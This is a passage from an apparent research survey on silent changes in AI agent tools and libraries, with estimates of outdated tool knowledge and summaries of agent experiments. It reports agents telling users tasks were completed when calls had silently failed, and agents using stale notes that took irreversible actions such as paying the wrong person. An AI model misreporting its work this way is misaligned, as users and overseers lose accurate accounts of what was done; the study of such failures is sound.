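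The profiles need some upkeep. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for one tool on each of four servers and applied them to 32 releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29. In the other three, all from DBHub, the developers had moved the relevant code, so the system flagged them for manual review. The checks added only about 10 milliseconds to a typical call in a deployment on three cloud machines when calls ran one at a time.

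A larger limitation is that the operator has to control the gateway and know exactly which code each server runs. A user of someone else's remote server usually can't do either. The system also protects a call only from when the model writes it until it runs. If an agent uses last month's notes to write a new call, the gateway correctly sends it to the current release, where the call may no longer mean what it did when the notes were written.

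### Definitions that are already wrong

A definition can also mislead an agent when nothing has changed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the tools' descriptions with their code. The model flagged four main kinds of inaccurate or incomplete description that could affect what an agent expects a call to do:

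| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The description gives an argument the wrong meaning | 3,449 |
| The code does something that the description doesn't mention | 931 |
| The description leaves out a side effect | 773 |
| The description promises something that the code doesn't do | 572 |

The paper sometimes calls the 3,449 cases servers and sometimes calls them instances. About 32% of the sample had the problem if the cases are servers, but the share is probably lower if they are instances, because one server can have several.

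The count also depends on the model's judgment, because the researchers didn't run the tools. The language model that Pan and colleagues used on Android code made mistakes at a similar task.

Some of these errors may come from past silent changes. If a developer changes the code but forgets to update the description, the description becomes wrong. A study of a single point in time can't show whether a wrong description was ever right, and Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track how descriptions drift over time.

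Fetching a tool's definition before every call doesn't protect an agent if the description is wrong. When a developer corrects the description, a program that compares definitions would report a change, even though the tool itself hasn't changed and every old call works as before.

### The rate that nobody has measured

The available figures measure the share of tools that developers modified or removed and the share of registry entries that changed. Both cover only what servers publish about themselves. No study reports how often a release changes a tool's behavior without changing its definition.

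Kim and Kang analyzed 32 releases from four servers, and two of the servers had hidden changes. These releases can't be used to estimate how often hidden changes occur, because the researchers chose them around changes they already knew about. The pilot study in *SchemaCaps* (2026), which looks for updates that widen what a tool can do, doesn't estimate a rate for MCP servers in general either.

Larger datasets don't yet fill the gap. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) gathered 284,845 tool records from 78,302 projects that appear to be MCP servers in *MCP-Eco*, but their June 2026 release is a snapshot. They plan to preserve successive versions, which would allow a better count of edits to definitions but not of hidden changes, because the records describe tools without testing them.

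To measure hidden changes, researchers would have to run the same calls on successive releases or compare the code as Zhang and colleagues did for Java libraries. The packages on npm make this possible in principle, but many old versions no longer run, and most servers need an access key or another outside service. For now, the closest substitute is the rate at which library functions change their behavior, but nobody has tested whether MCP tools change at a similar rate.

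## Working out the rate for one agent

Nobody has measured how much of an agent's knowledge about its tools is out of date, but the library studies allow an estimate. It depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a function's behavior changes in one release.
- *r* is the share of those changes that affect the way this agent uses the function.
- *k* is the number of releases between the version that the agent's knowledge describes and the version that runs its calls.

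What the agent knows about one function stays right through a release with probability 1 − *rp*. It has to survive *k* releases, so the chance that it has gone wrong is

1 − (1 − *rp*)^*k*.

Patch and minor releases have different rates. If *p*₁ and *k*₁ stand for patch releases and *p*₂ and *k*₂ for minor ones, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − *rp*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *rp*₂)^*k*₂.

When the result is small, it is close to *r*(*p*₁*k*₁ + *p*₂*k*₂), so halving *r* or the number of releases roughly halves it.

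### Fifty functions after twelve releases

Suppose an agent knows 50 functions, and developers have published eight patch and four minor releases since it learned them. That two-to-one ratio matches Zhang and colleagues' sample of Java libraries. Fifty is a realistic number. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 2,766 tools on 195 working servers, or about 14 each, so three or four servers would supply that many.

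At the rates that Sembid found, 1.10% per patch release and 4.06% per minor release, and with *r* set to 1, the chance for one function is

1 − 0.9890^8 × 0.9594^4 = 22%.

| *r* | Chance that one function has gone wrong | Expected number out of 50 | Chance of at least one, if changes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 11 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 71% |

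The values of *p* are also uncertain, but they affect the result far less than the choice of *r*. The corrected ranges for silent changes alone were 0.6% to 1.4% for patch releases and 2% to 5% for minor ones. With these ranges, the 22% in the first row becomes 12% to 27%, and the 2.5% in the last row becomes 1.3% to 3.1%.

### What the caller studies say about *r*

All three values of *r* in the table are assumptions. Several studies of callers bear on it, but most of them measured something else.

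In Li and colleagues' survey of Go, only 3.1% of signature breaks affected anything that a client program used, yet a third of the 151,589 client programs used at least one broken element. Neither figure can be used as *r*, because the first includes changes to functions that nobody in the sample called, whereas the formula starts from functions that the agent uses, and the second depends on how much of each library a program uses. The survey does show that a few silent changes can affect many programs. Of the 50,485 affected programs, 37% used a constant whose value had changed, and only 594 such changes were responsible.

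Ochoa and colleagues estimate that 7.9% of Java callers would break if they moved to the next release of a library. They also found that most kinds of signature break affect a caller as soon as it uses the changed element, so *r* would be near 1 for those breaks. A change in behavior, however, can affect only some of a function's inputs. Venturini and colleagues' figure of 11.7% for npm packages includes changes in behavior, but like the Go and Java figures, it counts affected callers, not affected uses.

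The 100 broken upgrades in *Who Broke Me?* give a closer estimate of *r*. Typically, one of three changed functions caused the failure, which suggests an *r* of about a third. The share should be lower in ordinary upgrades, because every upgrade there broke something.

The Java updates that Jayasuriya and colleagues studied allow a rough cross-check. Suppose a caller uses five functions from a library, the median for the failing tests in *Who Broke Me?*. If every change to any of those functions made a test fail, about 5% of patch updates and 19% of minor updates would cause a failure. The measured rates were 1.6% and 2.3%, which imply an *r* of about 0.3 for patch updates and 0.12 for minor ones. Tests that miss changes make these values too low. Updates that skip several releases, and callers that use more than five functions, make them too high.

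These clues suggest that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.3 for ordinary programs. It could differ for an agent, because the model chooses which arguments to fill in on each call. When Li and colleagues tested people-search calls for SilentProbe with all 20 parameters visible, two models filled in a parameter whose value they could not have known, such as a page marker, in every call, and five others never did. A model that leaves options out is exposed to changed defaults, while one that fills in every field is exposed to changes in how the service interprets each value. Two agents with the same tools can therefore have different values of *r*.

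### Changes that arrive together

The last column of the table assumes that functions change independently, but the clusters in the Java releases showed that they don't.

If an agent's knowledge of each of 50 functions has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the agent is wrong about 1.2 of them on average, whether the functions change separately or together. But the chance that it is wrong about at least one is lower when they change together. If every edit that affects the agent changes three of its functions at a time, that chance falls from 71% to 34%. With five at a time, it falls to 22%. Most agents would then have no errors, and the rest would have several at once.

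Changes fall in only some releases, but this matters much less. Even if they all occurred in a third of the patch releases and two-thirds of the minor ones, roughly the shares that had any break in the Java survey, the 71% would drop only to 69%.

Agent tools do seem to change in groups. *SchemaCaps* compared the tool definitions in successive releases of 39 MCP packages, looking for new or widened arguments whose names suggest they control where data goes or how a command runs. It found 84 such changes that left every old call valid, all in 20 of the 228 third-party release pairs. Two packages accounted for 62 of the changes. One, a server for controlling mobile devices, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The other, an error-tracking server, added a regional address to 15 tools.

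Such grouping also limits how precisely a survey can estimate the rate. The 84 changes were 14.5% of all the compatible schema changes in the sample, but that share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% when the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample package by package.

A different kind of clustering, in which the same functions change repeatedly, does lower the expected number, because only the first change to a function makes correct knowledge wrong. Suppose all the changes fell on a fifth of the functions, which then changed five times as often. At *r* = 1, 15% of the agent's knowledge would have gone wrong instead of 22%. At *r* = 0.1, repeat changes are so rare that the share would fall only from 2.5% to 2.4%.

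### How old each kind of knowledge is

Applying the formula to a particular source of knowledge requires converting the source's age into releases. The 45 packages from which *SchemaCaps* drew its sample published 1,856 stable releases in 21 months, about two per package per month. At that pace, the twelve releases in the example take six months.

These servers were official or heavily downloaded, and many others must release less often, since Liu and colleagues' 515 npm servers had only 18 versions each over their whole history. A release also counts only once somebody installs it. A user who keeps a local server at one version has a *k* of zero for anything the agent learned on that version. The provider of a remote server, however, can change it and so raise *k* without telling anyone.

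The table below gives the expected number of wrong items out of 50. The ages are assumptions chosen to be plausible. The first three rows use Sembid's rates, with two patch releases for every minor one.

| Source of knowledge | Assumed age | Patch + minor releases | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12 months | 16 + 8 | 20 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Stored documentation | 6 months | 8 + 4 | 11 | 6 | 1.2 |
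| The agent's own notes | 6 weeks | 2 + 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Definition read at call time | none | none | about 4 | about 2 | about 0.4 |

What a model learned about a tool in training is at least as old as the model's cutoff date. It may be older, because the training data also contains manuals and code from years before the cutoff, and nothing guarantees that the model learned the newest version best. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models wrote code using functions that the developers had already deprecated.

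Stored documentation is the simplest case, because a saved page has one date. Fetching a new copy resets *k* to zero for visible changes.

An agent's notes are usually younger, but their age can be hard to tell. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) distinguishes between records of single events, general rules that an agent distills from many events, and saved scripts that it can run again. A record of one call normally has a date, but a rule such as "this tool creates public repositories" may have lost its date, and then nobody can work out how many releases have passed since.

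Some systems delete records after a fixed number of days. Under the formula, an operator who wanted to keep the chance of error below 1% even for the oldest notes would have to delete them after about ten weeks if *r* is 0.1, and after about a week if *r* is 1.

The last row needs different evidence. An agent that reads the current definition before each call picks up visible changes without any lag, but it can still encounter a hidden change, like those Kim and Kang found in the Git and database servers, or a definition that was wrong from the start. Its rate therefore depends on how many definitions don't match their code today, whatever the cause.

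Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for mismatches between tools' definitions and their code on 2,214 servers. Their program extracts a tool's code and asks a language model whether the definition matches the code and, separately, whether the definition contradicts it. If the answers conflict, the program uses a further prompt to decide. It flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools it could check, or 11.2%.

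That share is probably too high. In a test on 400 real tools, the program caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 203 consistent ones, a false alarm rate of 4%. Few of the flags in that test were wrong because about half the tools were inconsistent. When most tools are consistent, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If the same error rates applied to the full survey, about a third of the flagged tools would be false alarms, and the true share would be about 8%, or 4 tools in 50.

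Not all of these faults would mislead an agent about a call it had reason to make. The most common fault, at 35% of cases, was a description of something the code didn't do. About a quarter involved side effects missing from the description. For example, one tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploaded the file to an outside service. Sixty percent of the faults were in 8% of the servers.

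The last row comes from a survey done at a single point in time, so it doesn't grow with time like the others. It also doesn't mean that reading the definition is worse than relying on six-week-old notes. Notes based on documentation would have the same errors and would also miss any changes made since. Only notes on observed results could avoid those errors.

An agent with several sources can't count on the lowest figure in the table either. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a field or an allowed value had changed, and the agent was given a definition that listed the new one. Agents that had used the old version still completed only 49% of the tasks. Their old knowledge led to failures even though they had the correct definition, so the rate for an agent's notes matters even if the agent also reads every definition.

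### From Java libraries to agent tools

The first three rows of the table take *p* from 21 Java libraries. For web APIs and MCP servers, some evidence points to a higher rate and some to a lower one.

One reason to expect more change is that many MCP servers are young, and some, like DBHub, are still below version 1.0. Ochoa and colleagues found signature breaks in 26.7% of pre-1.0 releases of Java libraries, compared with 14.6% of patch releases, but in Go the gap was small, at 28.4% compared with 25.1%.

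Another reason is that tools and web APIs let through mistakes that a Java compiler would catch. In SilentProbe, 44 of 61 violations of prose-only constraints were silent. If signature breaks became silent at the same rate, *p* would rise from 1.10% to about 1.4% for patch releases and from 4.06% to about 4.8% for minor ones. The increase is modest because signature breaks are much rarer than changes in behavior.

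Liu and colleagues' totals imply that developers edited the definitions of about 2.7% of MCP tools per update, slightly above the 2.1% per release that Sembid's two rates average. But the MCP figure includes reworded descriptions and leaves out hidden changes, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

On the other hand, the Java survey covers 20 years, during which signature breaks became much rarer. If changes in behavior did too, the current rate would be lower. MCP tools may also contain less code that can change. Most of the known Java cases came from changes to internal methods, while many MCP tools do little more than pass a request to another service. But that service can change without a new release of the MCP server, and the formula misses such changes because *k* stays at zero.

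Changed defaults, which caused the problem in the GitHub case, seem to be rare in published schemas. Among 580 schema changes that left every old call valid, *SchemaCaps* found only one that altered a declared default. This is weak evidence that defaults are stable, since a server can apply a default without declaring it in the schema.

Many listed servers don't work, so they can't change silently. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* selected 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and tried to start each one. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. On a hand-picked list, 66.7% worked. Researchers who choose popular or working servers will therefore tend to study better-maintained ones. This may be the right bias for estimating what agents experience, because agents can only use servers that run.

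The differences among MCP servers are probably larger than the difference between MCP and Java. In *SchemaCaps*, the official reference servers had 87 changed tool schemas in 337 release pairs, or about one for every four releases. The most downloaded third-party servers had 1,110 in 228, or almost five per release. The gap may be partly because the third-party servers have more tools, but an agent's risk still depends heavily on which servers it uses, and an average rate is a poor estimate for any single server.

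The formula fits web APIs poorly. Outsiders usually can't count a provider's releases, and version numbers in API specifications did not separate safe changes from breaking ones, so separate rates for patch and minor releases would mean little. A monthly rate would be more useful, and measuring it would require calling the API repeatedly.

### The measurement that would replace the assumptions

Researchers could measure *rp* directly, instead of estimating *p* and *r* separately, by replaying real agent calls on successive releases and finding the share that return a different result. They would need to set aside calls that failed with an error.

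Most of what is needed to work out the rate already exists. The random draw avoids favoring servers that work, and Wang and colleagues' panel of remote servers shows how to keep counting those that can no longer be reached. Old releases are also easier to run than Liu and colleagues' experience suggests. *SchemaCaps* installed each release with the dependencies available on its publication date, and 604 of 657 answered a request for their tools. But many of the third-party servers answered with dummy credentials, and actually calling their tools would often require a working account.

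The sample would have to be large. The 565 release pairs in *SchemaCaps*, with about 14 tools per server, would provide around 8,000 comparisons. At 2.1% per release and an *r* of 0.1, only about 17 would show a change that mattered to the agent. If most of the 17 came from two or three packages, the estimate would be very imprecise. Adding packages would help more than adding releases of the same packages. When the *SchemaCaps* researchers doubled the releases for their two dominant packages, they found only seven more of the changes they were looking for.

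## Whether agents notice that a tool has changed

Outdated knowledge about a tool does harm only if the agent acts on it and doesn't catch the mistake. The agent can catch it by reading the current definition or documentation before the call, by noticing something odd in the response, or by *read-back*, which means reading the stored state after a write to see what the call did. A rejected call gives the agent a reason to do one of these, but a silent change doesn't, so the outcome then depends on what the agent does on its own.

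### The same tool in two versions

Xu and colleagues tested this with three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. The agent saw tool definitions in MCP's format, which always matched the running version, and it could search the documentation or read back the stored data. If the agent sent a call written for the other version, the service accepted it and returned the same response as for a correct call. The service ignored unrecognized fields, left the stored data unchanged if a value was unrecognized, and interpreted numbers as the running version defined them.

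| Change | One version | Other version | Visible in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | yes |
| Direction of priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | no |
| Weekday numbering | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | no |
| Month numbering | 1 is January | 0 is January | no |
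| Unit of duration | minutes | seconds | no |

The documentation explained everything in some tests, but in others it gave only the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, without saying what the number meant. If that meaning changed, it was a hidden silent change.

Each test ended with a task such as scheduling an event. Some agents started with that task, while others had already completed a similar one in the same conversation, either on the same version of the service (valid experience) or on the other version (outdated experience). Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 tests on six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. They registered the design and predictions in advance for most of the tests with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation.

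| What changed | Where the agent could read about it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field, structure or allowed values | Documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field, structure or allowed values | Tool definition and documentation | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number | Documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number | Nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

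In every row, agents with outdated experience did much worse than agents with no experience. In one run, the current definition listed `guests`, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `attendees`, as it had in the earlier task. The service stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

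The last row is weaker evidence of carelessness. Agents without experience had to guess, and did well when the service followed a common convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience had a better reason for their mistake, because the user had told them during the earlier task what the numbers meant, for example that "priority 4 is the highest and 1 is the lowest". Nothing they could read before the call contradicted this, and many people would have made the same mistake.

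Xu and colleagues also changed the mail service's default for whether a reply goes to the sender or to everyone, much as GitHub changed what happens when a call leaves out `private`. Agents with outdated experience still succeeded in every run because they always specified who should get the reply.

### Why agents repeated the old call

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to agents copying the form of an earlier successful call without checking whether it is still right. Before their first write, agents with no experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where it explained a number. At most 6% of agents with experience did this search, whether or not their experience was still valid.

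The earlier call seems to be enough to cause this. In 135 of 144 runs with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent had not looked anything up during the earlier task, so the conversation contained no old documentation. Its first write still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs. Agents also copied details that didn't matter. When only the documentation described the interface, agents with experience always wrote the start time in the same format as before, while agents without experience used that format 77% of the time.

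More experience made agents less likely to succeed after a tool changed. With complete documentation, their success rate after the change was 46% if they had done one earlier task, 33% if they had done three and 26% if they had done ten.

Agents also copied good habits. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own history of an earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent read back the result. In the final task, 84% of agents then read back the result, compared with 30% with their own history, and success rose from 46% to 88%. Researchers who test agents on histories they wrote could therefore miss most of the problem.

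Trust could explain part of this behavior. Tools rarely change between two tasks in one conversation, so an agent that skips the documentation usually saves time and loses nothing. But trust can't easily explain why agents ignored the current definition, which they already had. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed `duration_minutes` and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why agents stop checking.

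The failure was weaker but still common when the experience came from stored notes instead of the same conversation. In these tests, the final task required information from the earlier task, such as the members of a review panel.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Success with valid experience | Success with outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
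| Retrieved parts of that file | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script and notes | 91% | 61% |

Agents whose experience was stored as notes or scripts searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% when it was in the conversation. This may be why they did better, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Stored facts can go out of date, just as stored calls can. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) gave agents tasks in simulated apps and repeated each task six times, changing the underlying data after the third. One task was to pay back a friend, identified by a phone number that later belonged to someone else. The success rate of agents that reused notes from earlier attempts fell from 83% to 18% after the change, while agents without memory succeeded 69% of the time. The agents with notes also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target,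 such as paying the wrong person, compared with one for those without memory. The tools hadn't changed, so these results don't show how agents respond to a new version of a tool.

### What made agents check

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make agents with outdated experience check whether a tool had changed. The table shows the average number of model calls per task with complete documentation.

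| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself in the user's request | 99% | not tested | 2.9 |
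| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |

Announcing the update barely helped, even though the notice included a date and referred agents to the documentation. An instruction in the system prompt to search the documentation made things worse. During the earlier task, 98% of agents searched it, but only 4% searched again for the final task, probably because they had read the old documentation carefully and saw no need to repeat the step. Putting the same sentence in the user's request made every agent search, which solved the problem as long as the documentation contained the answer.

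Read-back doesn't depend on the documentation, because the stored state shows what the call did. Most agents still made the outdated call first and then corrected it, which took 10.6 model calls per task when the documentation was incomplete. Agents with valid experience needed about three, whether or not the documentation was complete, so Xu and colleagues say read-back more than doubles the number of calls. But some of the extra calls went into fixing the mistake. They didn't measure how many calls the instruction adds when the tool has not changed, which is the usual case and would account for most of the added calls in practice.

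Having the service return the stored object used fewer resources, but not all agents looked at it. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the response showed the wrong result and the agent did nothing about it.

Read-back also explains most of the difference among the six models. In the tests where the definition showed the change, 97 runs made the outdated call and then read back the result, and 94 of them succeeded. Of the 184 that made the outdated call without reading back, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash was no better than the others at noticing the change in advance. Its first write used the old form in 88% of runs, but it succeeded every time because it read back after every write. MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5% of runs.

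### Errors are easier to notice than wrong values

In Xu and colleagues' services, the agent could see signs of a problem only if it requested the stored state. A changed tool may also return a result that looks wrong, which gives the agent another chance to notice the change.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of such silent errors, using a faulty calculator and a simulated robot. Models often accepted wrong answers that came without an error message, but they did better when briefly warned that the tool might be wrong. The models judged one output at a time, whereas an agent has to notice the problem in the middle of a longer task.

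In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents on 24 longer, multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel. Each run contained at most one artificial fault. The tool could time out, disappear, reject a parameter as if it had been renamed, or return a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
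|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The rate was almost identical for the three faults that produced errors, so the error message seems to matter more than the underlying fault. Agents also reported many problems that didn't exist (last row). Compared with this false-alarm rate, an error raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and a wrong value raised it by 32. A language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the cases they both checked.

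The six models were the ordinary and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The reasoning versions, which write out their thinking before they act, noticed faults less often than the ordinary ones, by 9.3 percentage points. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often but recovered about as often. All six models are small or old now, and one of the DeepSeek models often wrote its tool calls in a form the system couldn't run.

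Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. This didn't help. With a wrong value, the rate was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The instruction that worked for Xu and colleagues required the agent to fetch the stored state, which gave it new evidence, while Kraishan's only asked the models to reconsider the response they already had.

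*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern in five agents built on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, they passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but 48% of tests in which it returned bad data.

Agents can't always notice, though. If a stock price is 30% too high and no other tool gives the true price, the agent has nothing to compare it with. *SSCBench* (2026) raises this problem for fault-injection tests in general. Two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way, even though the agent saw evidence of the true value in only one. Some of the wrong values that Kraishan's agents accepted may have been impossible to detect.

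Agents do better when they get good evidence later. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes 3,175 runs in which researchers replaced one important tool output with a false or irrelevant one, then let the tools work normally. The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged, mostly without mentioning the contradiction. A permanent change to a tool is harder to recover from, because later calls to the tool show the same new behavior.

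### Tools that change in the middle of a task

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models available, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on fixing problems in real software projects. Partway through a task, the researchers saved the agent's state and continued from it twice, once as before and once with a change. They used 120 scenarios in 12 categories and tried each change at nine different points.

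All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of tasks without a change and 25% with one, and Claude Fable 5.1 went from 62% to 18%. Every system scored zero in two categories, one covering changes to tools, permissions, schemas or sessions and the other covering evidence that had gone out of date. A system scored in a scenario if it succeeded both with and without the change, or if it had finished before the change happened.

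Some agents may have noticed that a tool had changed even though all 17 systems scored zero. In this benchmark, a change to a tool makes earlier calls invalid, so an agent may well get an error. It must then find the current interface, finish the task, keep other people's work intact and, in some scenarios, check up-to-date evidence before finishing. An agent that misses any one of these requirements fails the whole scenario. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed partly because it hadn't checked the current evidence again after its last edits. The researchers confirmed that every scenario had a valid solution, but the scores don't measure how close any system came to one.

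Another test on five of the systems fits Xu and colleagues' findings. The researchers told the agent about the change, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the earlier conversation as well. Together these steps raised the score by 6 to 9 percentage points, but none of the five systems scored above 18%. Removing the conversation helped most in four of the five, as expected if agents are copying what they did before.

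*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models can adapt when the results make a change obvious. The benchmark gives 28 tools meaningless names, such as `fn_efc8`, and the agent has to find out what each does by trying it. Between tasks, seven of the names move to different tools. An old call to one of those names then either produces an argument error or runs a different tool, whose output has different fields.

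| Model | Episodes completed, names fixed | Episodes completed, names moved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 0% |

Each model ran 20 five-task episodes per condition, so small differences mean little. When Toh and colleagues also added random timeouts and strict time limits, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20%.

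Even the successful models adapted inefficiently. The seven names move in a cycle, so an agent that knows what each name used to do can follow the cycle to the tool it needs. Suppose the name that used to read files now lists folders. The agent next tries the name that used to list folders, and continues in this way until it reaches the file reader, which takes at most six extra calls. A task requires four tools, so the chance that at least one of them has moved is

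1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4) = 71%,

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from *n*. Multiplying this by six gives an average of about 4.25 extra calls per change, or 17 for the four changes in an episode. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 72 extra actions and Claude Sonnet 5 about 78. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither model had tried all 28 tools before the first change, and the method requires knowing what every name in the cycle used to do. But the models mostly searched by trial and error instead of using what they already knew.

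Agents also kept trying outdated names. Claude Sonnet 5 tried them 2.3 times per task, and Qwen 3.6 27B tried them 3.7 times. Giving agents a permanent record of what they had learned reduced the number of attempts for Qwen but raised it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2.4 to 2.8, possibly because the model failed to update its record.

### Code written for older versions of a library

The agents in these experiments learned about their tools while using them, but models learn much of what they know about popular software libraries from training data, which mixes code written for many versions.

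*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in a missing call, identify a function from its description, or recall its arguments, all without using tools. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Telling a model which version to write for made no measurable difference. Adding the function's description from the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, though this may partly be because the description identified the function in question.

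Cipollone and colleagues explain why access to documentation may not help an agent notice that a tool has changed. A coding agent looks something up when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, but it won't recognize one if it has no information that a function has changed. If the old function still runs, the agent also gets no error that would reveal the change.

Documentation doesn't guarantee correct code either. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 recent changes to Python libraries and asked for code that used the new version. About 75% of the answers used at least part of the change, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. The models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are much older than those Cipollone and colleagues tested. Many failures came from using the new function incorrectly rather than going back to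 the old one.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports library errors in 84 of 100 files written by models, but these included missing modules and wrong imports, which are easy to notice because they can stop the code from running. Ashik and colleagues cite a study in which models chose deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. Such functions often still work, so a program that uses them may run normally for a long time.

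*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring silent mistakes. It used 60 documented changes to Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` function more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals that a business had already stored. Each model saw the release note and an old program, then chose a repair from a list of code fragments. Without testing, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, would have released a wrong repair in 10% of attempts, compared with 21% for qwen3.6-35b-a3b, 24% for gpt-oss-20b and 40% for Qwen3-8B. Some of the 60 changes caused visible failures rather than silent ones. Still, the models made these mistakes after reading what had changed, so noticing a change does not ensure that an agent handles it correctly.

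### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models generally complete more tasks after a tool changes, partly because they complete more tasks in general. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues took the tasks each system completed without a change and measured the share it also completed with one. GPT-6 Astra repeated 30% of its successes and Kimi-K2.6 repeated 35%. DeepSeek V4-Flash repeated 31%, though it completed only about a third as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra without a change. Better coding ability therefore didn't make a system more likely to repeat a success. Only the weakest systems fell well below this range, with Qwen3-30B-A3B at 6%.

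The other studies give mixed results on whether stronger models handle changed tools better. In ScrambleToolBench, where the change was easy to see, the strongest models did far better than the rest. In LibEvoBench, GPT-5.5 had the smallest performance gap between changed and unchanged functions. But among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the larger models did better overall, yet their performance dropped just as much on recent versions as the smaller models' did. On altered MCP servers, where the agents had no outdated experience, GPT-5.4's performance dropped almost as much as that of the much older GPT-4o.

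Nobody seems to have tested the strongest models on the most important case, where an agent knows the old version of a tool and the new version silently accepts its outdated call. Three of the six models that Xu and colleagues tested also appear in SWE-Shift, where they completed 20% to 24% of the unchanged tasks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 67%. A stronger model might read the tool's definition more carefully or check its results more often. But the model that recovered best in Xu and colleagues' tests usually made the outdated call first, and succeeded because it always checked the result.

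## Detecting a change from definitions and release notes

Agents often repeat an outdated call even when the current definition shows that the tool has changed, so the host may need to look for changes itself. The methods that take the least work don't require calling the tool. The host can compare the tool's current definition with a saved copy or check the provider's release notes. It has to save its own copies because MCP's official registry doesn't store tool definitions.

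### Four checks on one small schema

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call is still valid. *SchemaCaps* uses this update as its opening example, and a host could check it in four ways:

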